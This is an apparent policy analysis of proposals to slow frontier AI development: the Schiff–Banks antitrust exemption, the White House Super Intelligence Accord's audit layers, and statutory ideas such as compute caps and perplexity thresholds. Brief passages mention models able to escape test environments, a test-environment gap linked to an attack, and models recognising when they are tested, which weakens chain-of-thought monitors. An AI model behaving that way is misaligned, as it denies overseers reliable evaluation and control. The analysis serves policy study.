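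The most developed proposal predates Amodei's essay by about seven weeks. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the Senate. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, sponsored it in the House. The sponsors modelled it on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but it covers much more than information sharing.

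The bill's exemption would protect any two or more "non-Federal entities", a term from the 2015 law that covers private companies of every kind. Start-ups, cloud providers and testing organisations could therefore use it, not only companies like OpenAI. The bill also borrows the 2015 law's definition of antitrust laws, which includes state laws so far as they are consistent with the federal ones, so the exemption would also help against suits by states.

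Companies could cooperate only on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", meaning the potential for AI to do one of six things:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, through theft, distillation or their own development, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantially help someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
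- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health;
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system;
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or serves one of the four countries.

This list would not let companies slow down to protect jobs or reduce misinformation. It is broad within security, though, because most of the definition depends on a model's "potential", with no minimum probability. A frontier model that is good at hacking probably already has that potential.

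Section 3 exempts two kinds of conduct. Under subsection (a)(1), companies may exchange information about a covered risk or help one another with it, for instance by lending software, hardware or staff. Under subsection (a)(2), they may agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Before they start, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the risk and the proposed restriction. The department does not have to approve it, and there is no waiting period, so companies could stop training the same day they file.

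The companies would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing covered risks, and only an insubstantial part of the action could serve any other purpose. The exemption is also an affirmative defence, so a subscriber could still sue, and the companies would have to prove that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and for security alone. That could be hard for a company whose slowdown also saved it billions of dollars on computing power.

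The bill's proviso against price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information applies only to subsection (a)(1). The proviso's absence from (a)(2) matters more for boycotts than for price-fixing, which would stay illegal anyway because (a)(2) protects only limits on AI that companies adopt for security.

Under section 4, the attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies fail to prove their purpose, or if the agreement would probably increase covered risks overall. An administration that opposed pacing might use the second ground to argue that a long American pause worsens the risk of dangerous AI development by China, which is a covered risk. However, if the companies prove their purpose and the pause reduces the risks, the attorney general could not stop it for harming customers too much. The companies would not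 have to choose the shortest pause that would work, although an unnecessarily long one might suggest another motive.

The public might never hear of such a pause, because the department would have to keep the notices confidential. It could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. The exemption has no expiry date.

The exemption's prospects in Congress are unclear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that the Schiff–Banks proposal had become part of that bill, according to Asianet Newsable. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which discusses chip exports in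 its account of the AI provisions under negotiation. If the exemption does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses.

### How a few words change the exemption

Suppose that OpenAI, Google and a cloud provider agree that the provider will not rent computing power to a smaller developer, because they consider its safeguards inadequate. Subsection (a)(2) covers agreements to limit the training "of artificial intelligence", without specifying whose. Read literally, it could protect this boycott, since the proviso against boycotts does not apply to that subsection. A court might still find that the larger companies also wanted to get rid of a rival, in which case they would lose the exemption.

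If Congress inserted "their own" before "artificial intelligence", the exemption would clearly not cover the boycott, but it would still cover a pause by the same companies in their own training. Other small changes to the clause would also have large effects.

| Change to subsection (a)(2) | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace "exclusive purpose" with "purpose" | A pause could qualify even if saving money were an equally important reason for it |
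| Delete "development" and "training" | Companies could hold back finished models together, but could not agree to stop building better ones |
| Delete "or otherwise limiting" | Companies could postpone a training run, but could not set a permanent cap on compute |
| Require the department's approval instead of notice to it | No slowdown would be exempt until the government agreed to it |

### Whether the law is the obstacle

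Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case for the bill, which the article's writers helped shape through the Law Reform Institute. They describe a researcher who finds a security flaw that also affects a competitor's model and wants to call a counterpart there before hackers exploit it. The company's lawyers cannot approve the call immediately, because whether it is legal depends on the facts of each exchange, and a busy researcher may give up rather than wait. A formal opinion from the Justice Department or the FTC often takes months.

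The best evidence for an exemption comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Each company sees only some of the suspicious accounts and network addresses, so they would need to combine their data to recognise a large campaign. Meserole speaks for the companies that would benefit from an exemption, but sharing signs of an attack would not obviously let them profit at their customers' expense.

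Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, says in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Woodward, who heads the division now, also suggested existing antitrust law was sufficient. Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

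The officials are probably right about sharing technical data. Just Security concedes that the 2015 law may not have changed much about what companies could legally share, but says it made the limits far clearer. Just Security does not measure how much more they shared afterwards. Fear of liability has also not stopped OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from holding safety talks.

Kanter's assurance is less useful to companies that want to slow down together, because he also says that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. In an example from Just Security, several American companies agree to offer their newest models only to trusted partners at first, to delay Chinese distillation. The government shares this security goal, but a court could treat the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest for coordinated delays, which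 are also the most controversial part of the bill.

Guidance might be a compromise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts whether companies that slow down together need special protection. Most rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies to companies that submit their plans for review. Another pointed out that the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition. If so, guidance can do little to protect a joint slowdown. This expert still preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it once it is obsolete.

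That flexibility is a disadvantage for a company deciding whether to rely on it. Trump has nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), so Woodward may soon have a successor. A company that had joined a two-year agreement relying on one official's letter could find that the next official disagreed with it.

### Whether companies would use an exemption

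An exemption would allow companies to coordinate but not require them to. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also discourage coordination. An exemption would be most useful in the middle range of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because it would let companies give each other the assurances they need. Below that range, they would have little use for it.

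If companies want to cooperate, an antitrust exemption could make their promises more reliable. Courts generally will not enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so a company cannot now sue a rival for quitting an unlawful agreement to pause development. Under an exemption, companies could write inspections and penalties into the contract and expect a court to uphold them.

Companies might well cooperate on giving the government earlier access to new models. A 2026 executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before release, after reports that officials had considered 90 days. A company might accept 90 days if its competitors did the same, but not if they could launch two months earlier. An agreement would remove that disadvantage while still letting every company release its model.

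Limiting first releases to trusted partners would be harder to sustain. If three companies have models of similar ability and one sells to everyone, Chinese developers can distil that one, and the other two gain nothing by waiting. SpaceXAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* examines the legislative proposals Amodei published in November, which would deal with such holdouts by putting a speed limit into law.

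Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists legal risks besides antitrust, including trade secrets, liability, export controls and duties to shareholders. Even with an antitrust exemption, for example, Anthropic's shareholders could accuse its directors of giving up profits without good reason.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from new competitors. Airlines, which Lehane cites as an example of cooperation on safety, are also a standard example of capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to the main American air routes from 1938 to 1978 and admitted no new major airlines.

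Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspects the AI companies of something similar. Speaking for himself, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency", according to The Indian Express. He also called the combination "moat-digging". His opinion matters because his agency is investigating several AI companies and he is a vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Task Force, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports.

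Regulation and an exemption would protect incumbents in different ways. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's $81 billion in annualized revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. The rule would keep some start-ups out of the market, and the exemption would let incumbents compete less with one another. Customers would have fewer alternatives if the incumbents slowed development or raised prices.

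Smaller competitors share the suspicion. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. According to PYMNTS, some lawmakers also worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest companies. David Sacks objects to regulation itself. In posts quoted by Fortune (2026), he predicted that an AI regulator would become "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the state offices that issue driving licences), with long queues of models waiting for approval while China went ahead. This is an argument against a licensing agency, which an exemption under the Schiff–Banks bill would not create.

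The cartel charge is most persuasive when companies write standards for everyone. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the blog aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model may be released. It also mentions Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of organisations exclusive access to a preview of its Mythos model so that they could find security flaws. Restricting access kept a capable hacking tool away from criminals, but also gave members an advantage over companies outside the group. A good safety reason therefore does not rule out capture, because the same arrangement can protect both the public and the incumbents.

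But a rule may be good even if a company would profit from it. A restaurant chain may support hygiene inspections because its smaller competitors would struggle to pass them, but the inspections may still prevent food poisoning. Critics of an AI safety rule therefore need to show that it does little for safety, or that a cheaper rule would do as much.

A slowdown that binds only the companies that join it is also a poor way to shut out competitors. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped improving their models for six months, Cohere could use the time to catch up. To prevent that, the leaders would also have to hold Cohere back, for example through a licensing law or by persuading cloud providers to refuse it computing power. A joint pause could still benefit the leaders by saving them money and preserving their ranking among themselves. The risk of capture is therefore a stronger reason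 to limit what an exemption covers than to reject every exemption, especially one for sharing technical data.

### Designing a narrower exemption

Several safeguards could reduce the danger of abuse, though each makes cooperation harder in some way.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Schiff–Banks bill | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government official at meetings | Safety talks that turn to prices or customers | Not required | Delays urgent technical exchanges |
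| Ban on exchanging prices and product plans | Companies using safety talks to coordinate their business | Covers prices and costs, but not product plans, and only when companies share information | Companies cannot arrange a delay without discussing dates |
| Open membership | Incumbents excluding smaller rivals | Any company may use the exemption, but no group has to admit it | Large groups find it harder to agree and keep secrets |
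| Advance filing | Agreements hidden from the government | Required for delays, but the notice is confidential | Filing alone does not stop a harmful agreement |
| Expiry date | An exemption that outlasts its purpose | None | Companies may hesitate to start long projects |
| Protection from private suits | Lawyers blocking useful cooperation for fear of damages | A defence that companies must prove in court | Customers may lose compensation if companies abuse it |

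Congress could require a government official to attend meetings about joint slowdowns but not technical exchanges. An engineer who warns a competitor about a flaw should not have to wait for an official to join the call. Chief executives discussing a six-month pause can wait, and their discussion is much more likely to turn to revenue.

Product plans are harder to keep private, because companies cannot agree to delay their models without revealing something about when they would otherwise have released them. Each company could reveal less by giving its timetable to an independent auditor, who would tell the others only the dates when the pause begins and ends. Mondaq recommends similar precautions under existing law, including defining projects narrowly and having each company make its decisions independently.

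Like the 2015 cybersecurity law, an AI exemption could expire unless Congress renewed it, and each agreement could have its own time limit. For example, a pause might end after 90 days unless the companies showed that the danger remained and that they had used the time to reduce it. This would address the objection that the bill does not require a pause to be as short as possible.

The most difficult choice is how far to protect companies from private lawsuits. The bill's affirmative defence might defeat a suit like the one the subscribers filed in September, but only after the companies had proved their motives, perhaps through years of evidence and testimony, so cautious lawyers might advise against a joint pause. Full immunity would reassure them, but customers could no longer challenge a bad agreement if the Justice Department ignored it. Congress could instead give full immunity only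 to agreements that the department had approved in a published decision, and keep the affirmative defence for the rest. Companies would then have a reason to seek approval, and customers would at least know what their suppliers had agreed to.

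## Voluntary commitments brokered by the White House

While Congress considered letting the companies make agreements with one another, the White House brought the rivals together and had each make the same promise about its own conduct. This milder approach needs no new law and carries less antitrust risk than a pact to slow down, although the companies could still run into antitrust problems if they discussed release dates at their regular meetings.

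### From the employees' letter to the Accord

In July, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked Washington to back an international effort to make a slowdown possible. On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which did not involve other countries and was not about slowing down. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title does not imply that the companies' models are far more capable than people.

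Each company promised four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December, administration officials met the six companies again and set dates for the four layers. The table uses the text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and takes the dates from a Reuters story carried by CNA (2026) and from Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

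| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
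| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed | "Aim to" hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The Accord contains no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. It requires companies to fix the problems they find, but lets them keep training the model in the meantime. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Gan notes that companies also do not have to publish their audit results.

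Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The December meeting, 65 days after the signing, produced deadlines but no announcement that any company had completed a layer. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, with more access than the Accord requires. The Accord's auditors only have to assess whether a company's controls work.

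### Testing agreements and the June order

A president had obtained promises from the industry before the Accord. Fifteen American companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and the White House (2024) announced the following July that Apple had joined them.

The Trump administration began with testing. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with several leading developers. According to the consultancy EY, the developers agreed to let CAISI examine frontier models before release. CAISI can therefore look for dangerous capabilities while the developer still has time to add safeguards, but only with the developer's consent.

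On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that extended this approach. Newsday (2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier signing because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's lead in technology. The order lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) adds that the order encourages developers to give certain operators of critical infrastructure the same early access. An electricity company, for example, could use a model that is good at hacking to find weaknesses in its own network before criminals can use the model.

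The administration reportedly completed its framework for the review in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The framework covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups told Trump that the framework "must be public" (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what the government tests for or what it expects a company to do when a model fails.

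Companies also had reason to doubt that the review was entirely voluntary. Forlini (2026) reports that after export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, the government worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they returned. OpenAI worked closely with officials before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model. A company that had watched a rival lose two products for several weeks would think carefully before refusing a request from the same officials. Fear cannot explain all of this cooperation, however, because several developers had agreed to testing before the controls on Anthropic.

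### The administration's position on speed

In June, the administration seemed to be moving toward closer supervision. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the executive order and in a national security memorandum issued four days later. The Accord, by contrast, takes a light approach that Trump called corporate "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

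The administration has said it does not want to slow AI down. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that Trump told executives at the September meeting, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead." Treasury Secretary Bessent said that people at the companies had to accept responsibility for safety. Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

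On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role. The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline. The force will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

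Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the task force's charter leaves risk management mainly to the industry. The task force will review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". That restriction rules out new legislation but leaves officials considerable power, because existing authorities include the export controls that removed Anthropic's models from the market. None of the duties the Journal listed concerns the pace of development.

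Clayton defended prioritizing speed by saying, "Being first will better enable us to address those risks." But a lead helps with that only if the country is willing to give up some of it to be more cautious.

### What a promise without penalties can change

A promise without penalties works best when it is easy to keep. A company that already monitors its models can hire an outside auditor without falling behind its rivals, and being the only one without an auditor would be embarrassing. Zuckerberg thought it significant that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the same commitment. However, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which trains its own models, attended the September meeting but did not sign.

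The Accord's layers can also change who knows about a problem. Before an audit, only a few engineers may know that a model can escape its test environment. After the audit, directors have this information in writing, and shareholders could sue them if they ignored it and the company suffered.

Existing law may supply some of the penalties that the Accord leaves out. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that broke their own privacy policies, on the ground that they had deceived customers. It could in principle do the same to a company that advertised safety controls it did not have. But it would first have to show that the company had broken a definite promise, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a commitment to "robust" controls. The commission's chairman is also a vice chair of Clayton's task force, so he would be enforcing a policy he had helped to run.

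The four layers closely resemble the way American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, knows that system well. During his tenure, the commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The Accord so far lacks equivalents of three safeguards in accounting: auditors apply published standards, a public body inspects the auditors of listed companies, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

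### Audits in a model of the race

Gan applies his model of three racing companies to the Accord. Because the Accord lets each company choose how much of its compute goes to capability research, a company gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits can still lower the risk if they lead companies to work more on safety, so Gan calculates what would happen if all three companies had to devote more compute to safety research.

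| Compute spent on safety | Capability research when companies race | Probability of catastrophe when they race | Probability under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Even when companies spend five times as much of their compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe stays above one half, partly because companies speed up once haste is less dangerous. They do the same when safety research becomes more productive. If the companies had kept capability research at 50 percent, the risk would be about 46 percent under Gan's equations. Racing harder therefore cancels about 8 of the 29 percentage points by which the extra safety work would have reduced the risk.

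The companies in Gan's model can speed up this much only because they earn nothing from serving customers during the race. When 25 percent of their compute goes to safety, they put the rest into capability research and serve no customers. Anthropic and OpenAI need revenue to pay for their computing power, so they could not do this and would probably offset less of the gain.

In the model, a large increase in safety work lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent, which is most of the reduction that a one-year slowdown would achieve. The milder rule in Gan's paper, which may delay development by no more than a year, leaves the risk at 47 percent. The common rule that lowers the risk to 4.1 percent nearly stops capability research.

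The Accord, however, does not require an increase of that size, or any particular amount of safety research. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if its safety team had not grown. Still, an audit can prevent harm without much compute. A reviewer who had noticed the gap in OpenAI's test environment, for example, might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well monitoring works, so it cannot show how much risk such audits would remove. Its more secure result is that audits alone do not reduce the reward for speed, and turning the four layers into law would not change that.

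### Audits as preparation for a later limit

Supporters of voluntary commitments can accept all this and still value the Accord as preparation. No government can enforce a limit on AI development unless someone can inspect what the companies are doing. Auditors who begin work now would learn how training runs operate, which records to ask for and how companies might hide a problem. In its June blueprint for federal rules, OpenAI counted the White House commitments and the partnerships with CAISI among the "building blocks" of a safety framework. OpenAI has an interest in presenting voluntary measures as progress, but the Accord itself also anticipates legislation.

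Recent history partly supports this argument. Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the promises that companies had made to him that summer, so voluntary commitments led to government policy within months. Trump ordered officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI soon after taking office in 2025, as Klare recounts. The government's testing body outlasted the policy that had created it, was renamed CAISI, and signed the agreements of May 2026. This suggests that training auditors could be useful even if this administration never limits the pace of AI.

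Voluntary audits could also delay a limit, because companies and officials can cite them as evidence that legislation is unnecessary. This will depend partly on what the first audits find and whether anyone outside the companies learns the results.

The Accord's auditors will also collect only some of the information that a limit on speed would require. They must assess whether controls work, whereas an inspector enforcing a limit would need to know how much compute each training run used and how capable the unreleased models were. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model also depends on rivals learning quickly that a company has sped up, but the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. Auditors could provide the missing information if they had access to training records and permission to report breaches to the government. The companies could grant both voluntarily at their next meeting,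 but the auditors would still need a limit to check them against.

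## Legal limits on pace that bind every company

A statute could set the limit that the Accord's auditors now lack. Unlike a private agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it would also bind any company that refused to join, and no company would need an antitrust exemption to obey it. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a shared limit does, so binding the holdouts matters a great deal.

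In exchange, the companies lose control over the limit, and the government has to choose it well. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it. As a result, opponents attack rules that no one wants, and supporters claim benefits that their preferred rule might not deliver. Leicht expects governments to try pacing eventually, and to use a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a better one.

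### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) to train a model. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to be close to the California law. It uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

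The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, above which it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. This power to block models mainly concerns those on the European market, so it would be of little use against a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only for its own research.

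None of these laws limits how fast a company may build more capable models, provided it publishes its framework and files its reports. Mowshowitz doubts that the reports constrain companies much. He points out in thezvi that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually follows, and he cannot see how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

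### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published what he called an early outline of federal legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to the plan, summarizes its five principles in detail:

1. Risk assessment. A company assesses a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. The company discloses serious incidents to the public, but may show sensitive material only to evaluators or regulators.
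2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and other areas of national security. They also try to break the protection around model weights and research secrets. Through a defined administrative process, the government may stop a company from releasing, training or internally using a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
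3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company has to admit them, and they may work for the government or for a licensed private organisation.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that has built a significantly more capable model waits "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Work on safety, security and alignment would probably be exempt.
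5. Pacing. A qualified agency sets levels of capability and the safeguards that each level requires, then blocks models that reach a level without them. Amodei suggests the federal testing body CAISI for this job.

The testing principle lets the government stop a model that looks dangerous. The pacing principle would also let the agency stop a model that poses no imminent danger if its developer has not built the safeguards for the model's level. A company with its safeguards ready would lose no time. The pace of development would therefore depend on the pace of safety work, which would give companies a commercial reason to do that work faster.

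Amodei wants a federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling," leaving states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every rule.

Regulators know much less about frontier models than the companies do, and Amodei's main remedy is the embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. A statute could compel access and punish leaks, as the law already does for bank examiners. Hot Air complains that the available evaluators come largely from the same safety movement as Anthropic and often share its funders. Hot Air does not show that they take instructions from Anthropic, but Musk or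 Zuckerberg could reasonably object to an inspector with ties to a competitor. Congress could bar evaluators with such ties, but that would shrink a small pool of qualified people.

Democratic control of Congress from January improves the proposal's chances somewhat. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democratic leaders have called for a bill on AI, but the White House may be unreceptive. Overriding a veto by President Trump would require a two-thirds vote in each house.

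### A cap on compute for capability research

The most direct way to slow research is to limit the computing power that companies use for it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then shift compute from capability research to safety work and serving customers. In one example from the paper, the share of compute used for research falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

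They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway period of AI-driven progress, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. A company that cuts research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute keeps a little under a quarter of its research compute, so it needs about two doublings to recover. If its total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, that takes about 12.5 months.

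The calculation also shows that a cap on the share of compute delays a company only once. After the company has made the shift, its research compute grows as fast as before, but a year behind, so a regulator that wanted another delay would have to lower the cap again. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

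Auditors can check a company's compute against its chips and electricity bills, which are hard to hide. It is harder to establish what the chips were doing, because a company could relabel a training run as product development or safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that holds up against such relabeling. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than leave out useful capability research, and they do not worry about activities that need little compute. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then the company could not use its remaining compute for safety or for customers.

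A company can also get more from each chip. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks efficiency gains explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A compute cap would slow the experiments that produce these gains but would not stop companies from using the ones they make. Amodei would rather have rules that block insufficiently safeguarded models than caps on compute.

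A cap on shares would burden small developers if it applied to them. Google can use its spare compute to serve hundreds of millions of users, but a start-up without a product has no other use for 85 percent of its chips. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting developers below a certain size. The main duties in both SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt developers below a revenue threshold.

### Capability thresholds and OpenAI's proposal

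A rule could instead require particular safeguards at each measured level of model capability. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put forward a version of this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each threshold.

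The limit relative to people goes further than Amodei's outline, which would let a company continue once its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. However, they give no number for the limit and don't say who would enforce it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they also leave the role of governments open.

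Altman and Brockman favour a measure called perplexity, together with other tests. A language model divides text into pieces called tokens and estimates the probability of each possible next one. Suppose that the tokens that actually came next in a text had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ according to the model. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published scores on the company's internal code. The table converts them into the probability the model typically gave the correct token (a geometric average), assuming natural logarithms.

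| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next stage | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

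Pachocki proposes a first common limit that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to work less well at the next stage, and models to become better at recognising when they are being tested.

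He also concedes four problems with the measure. Companies use different training data and test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in score will mean larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced thresholds would then allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence.

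The most serious problem with a legal limit on perplexity is that it doesn't account for later training, especially reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the company's reply to Pachocki. He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but said a complete system of pacing would have to address its drawbacks.

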